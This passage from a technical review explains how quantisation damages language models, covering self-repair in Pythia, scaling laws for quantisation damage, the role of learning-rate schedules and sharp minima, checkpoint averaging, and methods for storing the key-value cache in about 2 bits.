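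The six models have 410 million to 12 billion parameters and belong to Pythia, a family trained on the same texts in the same order. Gupta and colleagues set the outputs of the retrieval heads to zero, starting with the heads that contributed most. Removing ten heads caused a loss of 1.3 to 3.7 logits depending on the model, so they compared the models at the same loss, D = 0.5 logits, by interpolating between the settings they had tested.

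With no repair, the margin would have fallen by 0.5 logits in every model. In the 410M model, the repair added back about 0.55 logits, so the margin ended slightly higher than before the damage. In the 12B model, the margin still fell by about 0.38 logits, which is small compared with its original 4.32. "Mary" went from being 75 times as likely as "John" to about 51 times, so the model would still usually choose the right name.

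### Less suppression and a weaker backup response

Gupta and colleagues' first explanation is that larger models have less suppression to release. Before the damage, the suppression heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the 410M model, a quarter of its margin, but only 0.2 logits in the 12B model. Removing all the suppression in the 12B model could therefore have restored no more than 0.2 logits.

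Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overshoot and that later layers then reduce the excess. In the four smaller models, the preference for "Mary" over "John" peaked before the last layer and then declined, while in the 6.9B and 12B models it was highest at the end. Overshoot and suppression also broadly developed together during training. However, the overshoot disappeared from the averages when "Mary" was compared with all other tokens instead of "John", and the researchers did not test whether changing the overshoot would change the suppression.

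The other reason is that the net backup response was weaker in the larger model. To measure it, Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment on 2,000 new prompts with a loss of about 0.8 logits. In the 410M model, the other attention heads restored 80 per cent of the loss that remained after the release of suppression, compared with only 9 per cent in the 12B model. The results are more complicated when measured in logits.

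| Model | Lost (D) | Suppression released (R) | Backup (B) | Normalisation (N) | Harm (H) | H / D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 | −8% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 | −28% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 | −4% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 54% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 68% |
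| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 68% |

The total backup response was almost the same in the 410M and 12B models. It repaired a large share of the remaining damage in the 410M model mainly because releasing suppression had left so little to repair. The 1B and 1.4B models released practically no suppression and recovered through other heads instead, so the two explanations apply to different small models.

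The harm jumps between 1.4B and 2.8B rather than rising steadily with size, and its share of the loss is the same at 6.9B and 12B. The experiment used only one trained model of each size, so it cannot separate the effect of size from chance differences between training runs.

The larger models still have useful backup responses. Gupta and colleagues held the most helpful heads in the 12B model at their original outputs, so that those heads could not adjust to the damage. The harm rose by 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the other attention heads had been only 0.07 logits. Changes in other heads may cancel much of the helpful response. In the 12B model, 34 heads supplied most of that response, compared with one head in the 1B model.

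Suppression may also occur outside the two heads that Gupta and colleagues counted in each model. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Ahmad and colleagues found many neurons that opposed the main signal when the model judged whether a statement was true. Changes in such neurons would count as backup in the equation above, which would affect the explanation for the harm but not its measured size.

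### The same heads in 4 bits

Setting a head's output to zero is much more drastic than rounding its weights, so Gupta and colleagues also rounded the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits and left the rest of the model at full precision. For each model, they chose the number of heads that brought the lost contribution closest to 0.5 logits.

The share of the loss that reached the output rose from 0.55 in the 410M model to 0.91 in the 12B model, with some variation in between. In OPT, it rose from 0.41 at 125M to 0.98 at 6.7B. The same overall trend in a second family makes a chance result less likely, but OPT is an imperfect check because most of its models seem to have badly trained normalisation layers.

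The small models had less of an advantage here than when the heads were set to zero. The 410M model had repaired all of the damage from zeroing, but it repaired less than half of the damage from rounding. With ordinary 4-bit rounding, the 1.4B and 2.8B models never lost the 0.5 logits that the comparison required, even with 40 heads rounded in the 1.4B model and 170 in the 2.8B model.

Gupta and colleagues also tried pruning, which removes parts of a model. They switched off half of the attention heads, leaving out the suppression heads. When they chose the combinations that removed the most important retrieval heads, larger models repaired less of the damage. When they chose combinations at random, repair showed no steady trend with model size.

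### Why large models can still lose less in practice

The harm to the output is the lost contribution multiplied by the share that the network fails to repair. At 4 bits, this share was 0.55 in the 410M model and 0.91 in the 12B model. The larger model would therefore be harmed less if its heads lost less than about 60 per cent (0.55 / 0.91) as much as the smaller model's. In OPT, the corresponding threshold is 42 per cent. The experiment cannot show whether larger models meet this condition, because Gupta and colleagues deliberately made the losses similar.

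There is good evidence that larger models often suffer less initial damage. When Zhou and colleagues quantised whole Qwen3 models, the larger ones generally added less error in each layer, amplified it less, and kept more of their benchmark scores. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) likewise reports that, among models trained on the same amount of data, larger ones lose less when quantised. This finding is especially relevant to Pythia, whose models were all trained on the same data. But neither study measured the contributions of retrieval heads, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

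Larger models can both amplify errors less and repair less of the damage, because the two studies measured different things. Zhou and colleagues measured the error in the whole hidden state, while Gupta and colleagues measured only the part that affects the choice between two names. A layer can reduce the total error and still do little to restore the lead of "Mary". Cancellation between layers is much more general than the repair of lost heads. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's contributions even in undamaged models, in five of the seven families they tested.

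For several other reasons, the results may not hold for models in use. All the prompts came from 30 sentence templates, and the largest model in the comparisons across sizes had 12 billion parameters. The suppression heads always stayed at full precision, as did the backup heads in the 4-bit test. In a fully quantised model, these heads would also have rounding errors, which might weaken the repair. Small models could lose more from this because they repaired more of the damage to begin with.

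The experiment is good evidence against assuming that a large model will tolerate a compression method because a small one did, but much weaker evidence that larger models generally lose more. Gupta and colleagues' concern seems most relevant when compression damages the heads that support one ability, but they have not tested whether such damage explains uneven losses in practice.

### Internal damage that perplexity can miss

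Because of self-repair, a model's output can look normal even when parts of its computation have changed. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, looked for such changes with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Duan applied the same autoencoder to the original and quantised models on the same text and measured how well each feature's activations correlated between them. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9, was "degraded" if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and was "damaged" if it was below 0.5.

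The results for Gemma-2-2B with simple rounding were:

| Weights | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 bits | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 bits | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 bits | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 bits | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved even though almost a fifth of the features had degraded. The improvement appeared in repeated samples of text. But the original model's perplexity was 458.5, which is very high. Duan had split the text into 256-token blocks and reset the context for each. With a longer context, perplexity fell to 46.4, still far above the 8.8 that Davidsson and Nugues measured for the larger Gemma 2 9B on Wikipedia text. An improvement from such a poor starting point is weak evidence that 7-bit rounding would improve, or even preserve,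 the model's predictions in normal use.

The feature measurements do not depend on the perplexity test. They show that the changes were gradual and that features with weak activations were the least likely to survive. At 6 bits, 5 per cent of features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92 per cent in the highest quarter.

Duan ran the same test on the much smaller Pythia-70M. At 4 bits, 14.5 per cent of its features survived, a share similar to Gemma's, but its perplexity rose by 371 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for Gemma. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the two models come from different families and Duan used different autoencoders for them. If anything, it suggests that internal changes harmed the larger model less, contrary to the trend Gupta and colleagues found.

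A degraded feature may also still work. Duan measured correlations and did not test whether the changes in features affected the model's answers. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) studied small quantised models that can still write rare words but no longer define them. It suggests that slightly degraded features may work individually but fail when a precise meaning requires many of them at once. This is a hypothesis, because the experiments did not examine the models' internal features.

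## What training runs show about why some models are fragile

The Pythia models in Gupta and colleagues' repair experiment were all trained on the same text, so the small ones received far more of it for their size. After 206 billion tokens, Pythia-160M had received about 1,300 tokens per parameter and Pythia-12B about 17. If long training makes weights harder to round, small models may be fragile because they were trained on so much text per parameter rather than because they are small.

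Two studies from 2024 proposed such an effect and expressed it in formulas. Later experiments traced much of it to the way training ends.

### Two scaling laws from 2024

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many training runs to predict a model's loss, the logarithm of its perplexity. The two laws here predict the damage from quantisation, meaning the rise in loss after rounding the weights.

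In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, then quantised their weights with GPTQ. Their formula is

damage = C · (D^0.51 / N^0.34) · e^(−P/γ)

D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters (excluding the vocabulary vectors), P is the number of bits per weight, and C and γ are constants. The formula explained 97 per cent of the variation in the damage. AWQ and round-to-nearest gave the same pattern with slightly different constants.

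Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, used larger models. They took 20 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, from each of six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and quantised them to 2, 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ. Their formula, with the same symbols, is

damage = 0.017 · D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 · P^5.4967)

At 4 bits, it gives these rises in loss:

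| Parameters | 1 trillion tokens | 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 70 billion | 0.06 | 0.20 |

A rise of 0.33 in loss multiplies perplexity by 1.39. Training on ten times as many tokens multiplies the damage by about 3.4, while using ten times as many parameters reduces it by about 40 per cent. The formula by Kumar and colleagues gives a 3.2-fold increase and a 55 per cent reduction.

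Both formulas therefore predict less damage in larger models when the amount of text is the same, but more when the text grows in proportion to the parameters. Increasing text and parameters tenfold doubles the damage in the formula by Ouyang and colleagues, from 0.10 to 0.20, and raises it by 45 per cent in the other. This predicted disadvantage is less certain than the separate effects of text and size, because it depends on a small difference between two exponents. Kumar and colleagues treat their exponents as similar enough for the damage to depend roughly on tokens per parameter, and warn that the fitted values vary with architecture and data.

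More text also improves the original model, so it does not necessarily make the quantised copy worse. In the scaling law that Kumar and colleagues use, limited training text adds a term B · D^(−β) to the original model's loss. Extra text stops helping the quantised copy when

β · B · D^(−β) = 0.51 · damage

Since β is about 0.50, this happens roughly when the damage from rounding equals the loss from limited training text. The smallest model passed this point in the experiment, and its quantised loss rose with further training. At 8 bits, the formula puts the turning point at an unrealistically large amount of training text.

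Ouyang and colleagues used their results to predict severe damage at 2 and 3 bits in models trained on 100 trillion tokens. That is far more than the 206 billion tokens in their data, and the constants in their formula do not seem to transfer to newer models. Chen, Beyer and colleagues measured a rise of 0.017 in 4-bit Qwen3-8B, which would fit the formula only if the model had trained on fewer than 40 billion tokens. By comparison, Llama-3-8B, which is the same size, trained on about 16 trillion tokens, or 2,000 per parameter. Different 4-bit formats may explain part of the gap. Ouyang and colleagues report that a formula of the same shape also fits Llama and Qwen models, but only after refitting its constants to those models.

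### The jump when the learning rate falls

The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights. Developers usually lower it before training ends, which reduces the model's loss. A cosine schedule lowers it gradually over most of the run, while a warmup-stable-decay schedule keeps it constant for most of the run and lowers it only near the end.

In both scaling laws, the effect of more training text is hard to separate from the effect of a lower learning rate. Ouyang and colleagues took their checkpoints from single training runs, so later checkpoints had seen more tokens and also had lower learning rates. Kumar and colleagues trained a separate model for each amount of text, but they used cosine schedules, in which longer runs spend more steps at low learning rates. They found the same trend with a linear schedule, but longer runs also spend more steps at low learning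 rates under that schedule.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) examined the learning rate directly in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. They quantised hundreds of checkpoints from six open model families, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The clearest case is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion of its 11 trillion tokens. The damage from 4-bit quantisation rose quickly at first, then stayed nearly level for the rest of that phase. When the learning rate fell, the damage jumped well above any earlier level, although the unquantised model was still improving.

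Damage in the OLMo2 models similarly grew slowly during a cosine learning-rate schedule and sharply during a short, steep decay at the end. The pattern was less regular in other families. The 4-bit damage in Amber-7B also rose after a brief disturbance in training, which the researchers could not explain, and Apertus-8B had large, fluctuating errors from the start.

SmolLM3's developers lowered the learning rate only once, so that run doesn't show whether the amount of training text matters. An earlier decay might have caused a smaller jump. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tested this by training a 160-million-parameter model at a constant rate and making copies in which the rate fell after different amounts of text, from about 10 to 100 billion tokens. All the copies ended with similar damage from 4-bit quantisation.

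Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also repeated part of the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, using models with 70 and 160 million parameters. With cosine schedules, the damage grew with the amount of training text, as before. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, it grew more slowly in the 70M model and did not grow in the 160M model. They conclude that the learning-rate schedule caused most of the earlier trend.

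The peak learning rate also affects how much quantisation degrades a model. In the 160M model, peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003 gave similar loss before quantisation, but the higher rate gave lower loss at 3 and 4 bits. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained OLMo2-7B on 300 billion tokens at four different rates, although quantisation did less damage to that model. A developer who chooses a learning rate only by the loss before quantisation can therefore end up with a more fragile model for no benefit.

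### Sharp and flat minima

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues suggest that a falling learning rate leads the model into a sharper minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss more. Let w be the trained weights, δ their rounding errors and L the loss. For small errors,

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the slope of the loss, and the matrix H, called the Hessian, describes the loss's curvature. Near the end of training the slope is small, so the damage is approximately ½ δᵀHδ.

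If a single weight has a rounding error of 0.1 and the curvature is 2, the damage is ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.01. If the curvature is 20, the same error causes damage of 0.1.

With many weights, the total also depends on the direction of the errors. If they are independent and each has the average squared error s²/12 of simple rounding, where s is the step of the grid, the expected damage is

(s² / 24) · tr(H)

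The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the individual weights' curvatures. A finer grid reduces s, and training to a flatter minimum reduces the trace. GPTQ rounds weights so that their errors offset each other, so the formula gives only a rough estimate of the damage from GPTQ.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues estimated the trace throughout the training of their 160M model. It stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the rate fell, much as the quantisation damage did. Models with higher peak learning rates ended in flatter minima. Quantisation moved their weights further from the original values but raised their loss less, so smaller rounding errors cannot explain their greater robustness. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for post-training quantized large language models*, also identified the shape of the loss around the trained weights as a key factor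 in how well quantised models perform.

These results are correlations. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, came closer to a causal test by training models to find flatter minima. Their method, sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for

min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)

In each step, it moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss most, then uses the slope at that point to update the original weights.

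In a 60-million-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens, this method reduced the damage from 4-bit quantisation from 0.14 to 0.08. With the most training text, it reduced the damage by a factor of two to three. The method roughly doubles the computation per step, but Watts and colleagues kept much of the benefit when they used it only in the last 10 per cent of training, while the learning rate was falling.

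They also tried the method on OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. After a further 50 billion tokens, the model's average score was 42.9 per cent with the method and 43.2 per cent with the standard recipe. When quantised to NF4, the model trained with the method lost 40 per cent less than the standard version.

The benefit can be much smaller. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) reports 4-bit results for Pythia-70M with several optimisers, the rules for turning slopes into weight changes. Sharpness-aware training reduced the rise in perplexity from 11.0 to 10.2 per cent with Muon, and from 11.1 to about 10.4 per cent with AdamW, the most common optimiser. It did not help with plain gradient descent.

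Together, these experiments are good evidence that training choices affect how well a model withstands quantisation, but weaker evidence that curvature fully explains this. Watts and colleagues checked the curvature formula only for changes caused by further training on new data, where it usually overestimated the damage, especially in models that had trained on more text. The formula may also be less accurate at 2 or 3 bits, where rounding errors are large. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports a direct test of whether a falling learning rate makes SmolLM3's minimum sharper, but the researchers considered their 2,000-step run too short to be reliable.

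### Averaging checkpoints

Keeping the learning rate high would avoid the jump in damage, but the model would be worse before quantisation. An alternative is to average the weights of several recent checkpoints, which removes some of the random variation each checkpoint has from the order of the training data.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160M model on 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate and averaged five checkpoints at a time, saved 500 steps apart. Before quantisation, the averaged model was worse than the copies trained with a falling learning rate, but at 3 bits it was better than all of them. Averaging also improved OLMo-1B before and after 4-bit quantisation.

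Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, explain when averaging helps. Older checkpoints reduce the random variation but leave out some of the latest progress. For ten checkpoints saved 500 steps apart, with independent variation in each, their formulas give:

| Weighting | Average age | Random variation left |
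|---|---|---|
| Latest checkpoint only | 0 steps | 100% |
| More weight on recent checkpoints, declining linearly | 1,500 steps | 12.7% |
| Equal weights | 2,250 steps | 10% |

Their theory predicts that the coarser the rounding, the more important it is to remove variation rather than preserve recent progress. In their 125-million-parameter models, averaging checkpoints equally worked better at 2 bits and giving recent checkpoints more weight worked better at 4 bits, as predicted. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, averaging also gave lower perplexity after quantisation than two schedules that lowered the learning rate, with the largest improvement at 2 bits. These are small models, so the best weighting may differ in larger ones.

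### How much the amount of text still matters

The learning-rate schedule does not fully explain why training on more text makes models more fragile. When Watts and colleagues trained 60M-parameter models in the standard way on 12 to 192 billion tokens, 4-bit rounding did much more damage after the longer runs. Models trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule also became more fragile with more text, although Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues had found that this schedule largely removed the trend.

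Differences in the amount of training text per parameter may explain the disagreement. The longest run by Watts and colleagues used 3,200 tokens per parameter, compared with 625 for the 160M model in which the damage stayed level. Extra text may therefore increase the damage mainly in small models with extremely long training. But SmolLM3 also received more than 3,000 tokens per parameter before its learning rate fell, and its damage had hardly grown since early in training. Lowering the learning rate earlier in copies of SmolLM3 would show whether the extra text made the final jump in damage larger.

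The newer scaling laws in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) and *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) are for models trained with quantised numbers, rather than models quantised after training. They therefore do not settle why some models are fragile when quantised afterwards.

The challenge to the 2024 laws is mainly about how the amount of training text affects the damage from quantisation. It does not dispute their finding that larger models degrade less when trained on the same amount of text. *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) suggests that larger models may have wider regions of low loss around their weights, which could explain the difference, but that is still a hypothesis.

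Whether quantisation damages a larger model less than a smaller one depends on how much more text the larger model was trained on. According to the formula by Ouyang and colleagues, a model with ten times as many parameters could train on 2.7 times as much text before its damage equalled the smaller model's. The formula by Kumar and colleagues gives 4.8 times. If the learning-rate schedule caused some of the damage that seemed to come from extra text in their experiments, large models could train on even more text before losing their advantage.

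## Experiments on the key-value cache

Errors in the key-value cache arise while the model is running, unlike errors in rounded weights, and they can grow. Each new token attends to the rounded keys and values of earlier tokens, so the key and value it adds to the cache already reflect those errors. A cache format that is harmless in a short answer can therefore damage a long one.

### How much memory the cache needs

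Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and in each layer it stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, with 128 numbers in each. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number, one token needs

32 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes = 128 KiB

For the longest text the model accepts, 131,072 tokens, the key-value cache takes up 16 GiB, about as much as the model's weights. Storing the cache in 4 bits would reduce this to 4 GiB, and 2 bits would reduce it to 2 GiB, plus a little for the scales in each case.

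A server that handles many requests at once needs a separate cache for each. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PM-KVQ*, give the total for 16 requests of 32,768 tokens to three reasoning models:

| Model | Weights | Cache | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama-8B | 16 GB | 64 GB | 128 KiB |
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen-32B | 64 GB | 128 GB | 256 KiB |
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama-70B | 140 GB | 160 GB | 320 KiB |

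The 70B model has almost nine times as many parameters as the 8B model, but its cache is only 2.5 times as large. The larger model has more layers but caches the same amount per token in each one. Quantising the cache therefore saves a larger share of the total memory in small models.

### How rounding errors affect attention

Attention compares the current token's query q with each key k by computing a score

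s = q · k / √d

where d is the number of entries in each vector, 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values v:

a(j) = exp(s(j)) / Σ exp(s(i))

output = Σ a(j) · v(j)

If rounding changes a key by ε, the score changes by δ = q · ε / √d. This multiplies the token's weight relative to every other token's by e^δ. A score error of 0.1 changes the relative weight by about 10 per cent, and an error of 1 by a factor of 2.7. If every score is off by the same amount, the errors cancel and the weights do not change.

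The harm depends on how close the other scores are. In both cases below, rounding lowers the score of the right token by 1.

| Situation | Scores before rounding | Weight of the right token | Weight after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clear match | 10 for the right token, 0 for each of 1,000 others | 95.7% | 89.0% |
| Near-tie | 10 for the right token, 9.5 for one rival | 62.2% | 37.8% |

With a clear match, the output is still mostly the right token's value. In the near-tie, the rival token now has the larger weight, so the output is mostly the wrong token's value.

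An error in a value has a milder effect than an error in a key. If the value of token j is off by η, the output is off by a(j) · η, where a(j) is the token's attention weight, so a token with 1 per cent of the attention weight passes on 1 per cent of its error. Errors in different values also partly cancel. If 100 tokens have equal weight and their errors are independent and equally large, the combined error is a tenth as long as a single token's error.

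Measurements show that keys need more precision than values. In *MixKVQ*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) quantised the cache of Qwen2.5-7B with different numbers of bits for keys and values and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Bits per key | Bits per value | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 6.46 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 6.81 |
| 2 | 4 | 8.13 |
| 2 | 2 | 8.87 |

Compared with storing both keys and values at 4 bits, reducing only the values to 2 bits raised perplexity by 0.06, while reducing only the keys to 2 bits raised it by 1.38.

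### Separate grids for keys and values

Keys are also harder to round. According to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), they have outlier channels that account for most of the error, whereas values are better behaved. Here are three tokens' keys with one such channel:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 9.0 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Token 2 | 9.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Token 3 | 10.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

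A 2-bit grid has four levels. If each token has its own grid, the levels for token 1 are −0.3, 2.8, 5.9 and 9.0, so 0.4 rounds to −0.3, an error of 0.7. If each channel has its own grid, the steps between levels are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 for the three channels, and no error exceeds 0.2.

KIVI, a 2024 method, made it standard to quantise the cache in groups, with one scale per channel for keys and one per token for values. Per-channel scales are impractical when a chip multiplies directly in the short format, but KIVI avoids this problem by converting the keys back to 16 bits before using them. For values, per-token scales mean that a token with extreme numbers gets a coarse grid without coarsening the grid of a token that matters more to the output.

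KIVI cannot set a channel's scale until several tokens have arrived, so it keeps a small window of recent tokens at full precision. Many later methods do the same, and some also keep the first tokens of the text at full precision.

Other methods from 2024 handle the outliers differently. KVQuant stores a small share of extreme numbers separately at full precision. QuaRot multiplies keys and values by an orthogonal matrix. *BellowsKV* (2026) explains that this makes every stored number a mixture of all the channels, so no single channel can dominate a scale.

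### How errors build up as the model writes

In prefill, a program can compute the keys and values of the whole prompt before rounding any of them, so the cache contains only the errors from a single rounding. In decoding, the rounded cache slightly changes the output of attention in the first layer, and therefore the hidden state passed to the second. The second layer computes the new token's key and value from that hidden state, and rounding them for storage adds further error. Attention for every later token uses these cached entries, so errors build up over both layers and tokens.

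Most tests of cache quantisation use a long prompt and a short answer, so they miss much of this effect. In *KVarN*, Muller, Bich and colleagues (2026) devised a quick way to include it. They divided a fixed text into blocks and quantised the cache after each block, so the model processed the next block with the rounded cache. In Qwen3-4B, the error in the output of attention grew with the length of the text. Because the text was fixed, this growth came entirely from the numbers in the cache. Quantising block by block also made it harder for the model to find a sentence hidden in a long text.

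When a model generates its own text, a wrong token can also cause later errors. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model with a 2-bit KIVI cache calculated 2 + 14/13 as 30/13 instead of 40/13 while solving a geometry problem, and its final answer was 429 instead of 468. Sampled answers vary anyway, so the quantised cache may not have caused the error, but the example illustrates how a single wrong digit can spoil a long calculation.

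The test scores are consistent with errors accumulating over long answers. With 2-bit KIVI, Llama-3.1-8B kept 94 per cent of its score on LongBench, a set of tasks with long prompts and mostly short answers. DeepSeek's R1 version of the same model kept only 80 per cent of its average score on four reasoning tests, in which it wrote long answers. The tasks and the models' training also differ, so accumulation may not explain the whole gap.

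Quantising the cache can also lower scores on long prompts. On a LongBench test that asks questions about a document, 2-bit KIVI lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 56.4 to 45.9, but on news summarisation the score fell only from 27.2 to 26.8. Errors in the attention weights of a few tokens probably harm answers more than summaries, because an answer often depends on one passage while a summary draws on many.

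### Keys of the wrong length

Muller and colleagues argue that a particular kind of error causes most of the damage. A rounded key can differ from the original in length, in direction or in both. If k̂ is the rounded key and θ is the angle between it and the original key k, then

‖k − k̂‖² = (‖k‖ − ‖k̂‖)² + 2‖k‖‖k̂‖(1 − cos θ)

where the first term is the error in length and the second is the error in direction.

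Suppose a key has length 10, points in the same direction as the query and has a score of 10. If rounding stretches the key to a length of 12, the squared error is 4 and the score rises to 12, which multiplies the token's relative weight by e², or 7.4. Turning the key by 11.5 degrees gives the same squared error but lowers the score only to 9.8, which cuts the relative weight by 18 per cent. The turn could matter more for a query at a different angle.

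In Qwen3-4B's cache, the largest key errors were overwhelmingly errors in length. Muller and colleagues then replaced some of the rounded numbers with the exact ones. Correcting the worst 5 per cent of errors reduced the KL divergence more than correcting the other 95 per cent, although the other 95 per cent accounted for more of the total squared error. This is good evidence that a few large errors cause most of the harm, at least in this model. A method can therefore reduce the average error and still leave the most harmful errors uncorrected.

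Their own method, also called KVarN, targets these errors in three steps:

1. It rotates each token's key and value, which spreads outliers over all channels.
2. When a block of 128 tokens is complete, it rescales the channels and the tokens in turn until all of them have a similar spread of values.
3. It rounds the result to 2 bits and stores both sets of scales, so that the program can restore each token's length.

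Rotation alone corrects many lengths, but it works poorly for very long and very short keys. The rescaling takes 1.9 milliseconds per block, compared with 1,050 milliseconds to generate the 128 tokens. Including its scales, the format uses about 2.3 bits per number.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and HumanEval (164 programming problems). Muller and colleagues averaged three runs of each test and used the reasoning version of Phi-4.

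| Cache | Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | Qwen3-4B, HumanEval | Phi-4-14B, MATH500 | Phi-4-14B, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 82.6 | 88.8 | 84.9 | 88.9 |
| KIVI, 2 bits | 77.8 | 86.4 | 74.4 | 74.6 |
| QuaRot, 2 bits | 78.9 | 86.3 | 77.0 | 87.0 |
| KVarN, 2 bits | 79.2 | 88.4 | 84.8 | 88.2 |

KVarN caused almost no loss in the 14B model. In the 4B model, it still lowered the MATH500 score by 3.4 points and was barely better than rotation alone, so correcting the lengths does not remove all the damage.

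Muller and colleagues also tested whether models could find the right entry in a long list. Each line had a number and a random ten-character code, and the model had to repeat the code from one line. With 100 lines, all three models they tested still answered at least 95 per cent of the questions correctly with KIVI. With 600 lines, the scores were:

| Cache | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4-14B |
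|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 90% | 92% | 95% |
| KIVI, 2 bits | 74% | 83% | 82% |
| KVarN, 2 bits | 85% | 89% | 95% |

Each list length had 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The larger losses on longer lists are consistent with the near-tie example, because a longer list has more lines that resemble the right one.

### Other ways to store the cache in about 2 bits

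Liu and colleagues delay the rounding instead of changing the grid. Their method, PM-KVQ, reserves enough memory for the longest permitted answer at the final precision, but first stores the cache in 16 bits. Each time the memory fills, PM-KVQ halves the number of bits. With a limit of 32,768 tokens and a final precision of 2 bits, the cache drops to 8 bits after 4,096 tokens, to 4 bits after 8,192 and to 2 bits after 16,384. The model therefore computes its early keys and values from a much more accurate cache than if it had used 2 bits from the start.

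PM-KVQ does not round the cache for answers shorter than 4,096 tokens, so "2-bit" describes only the longest answers. It saves no memory on short answers, whereas a KIVI cache is small from the start. A server that can share unused memory between requests would therefore benefit less from PM-KVQ than the equal-memory comparison suggests.

Each reduction in precision must also round values to the nearest available level. A 4-bit number ranges from 0 to 15, and the four 2-bit levels over the same range are 0, 5, 10 and 15. The simplest conversion drops the last two binary digits, which turns 3 into 0 although 5 is closer. Liu and colleagues tested this method on DeepSeek's R1 version of Llama-8B with a final precision of 4 bits. The model scored 12.1 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics problems, compared with 38.3 per cent with correct rounding and 44.2 per cent with a 16-bit cache.

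PM-KVQ also gives more bits to the layers whose errors affect the model's loss most. These tended to be the later layers and, in the Qwen models, the first one. *MultiAlloc* (2026) likewise reports that some layers tolerate fewer bits than others, and adds that certain tokens contribute a disproportionate share of the error.

PM-KVQ needs calibration text to set the scaling of its key channels. Short texts give poor calibration because models mark a token's position by rotating pairs of key channels, some of them very slowly. In the 7B model, the slowest pair takes 54,410 tokens to complete one turn, so a 2,048-token text shows only a small part of its range. Liu and colleagues therefore multiplied the position numbers by four, so that the same text spanned the positions of an 8,192-token text. In their test, accuracy rose from 46.7 to 48.3 per cent, but with 15 problems and four answers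 to each, this is a gain of only one correct answer in 60.

MixKVQ, the method of Zhang and colleagues, decides channel by channel. The score error is a sum over channels, and each channel contributes its rounding error multiplied by the query's value there. A large error is harmless if queries are always close to zero in that channel. MixKVQ therefore ranks channels by

average size of the query in the channel × step of the channel's grid

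and stores the highest-ranked key channels in 16 bits, the next in 4 bits and the rest in 2 bits. All values get 2 bits. In one layer of Qwen2.5-14B, the two factors were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.16, so the step alone is a poor guide to which channels matter. When Zhang and colleagues ranked channels by the step alone, accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems fell from 60.0 to 53.3 per cent in a 14B model and from 40.0 to 33.3 per cent in an 8B model. Each of these differences is only 4 problems out of 60, but both point the same way.

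*SQuat* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the same property of the score. It finds the directions in which queries mostly lie and keeps the keys' rounding errors at right angles to them, so that q · ε is close to zero.

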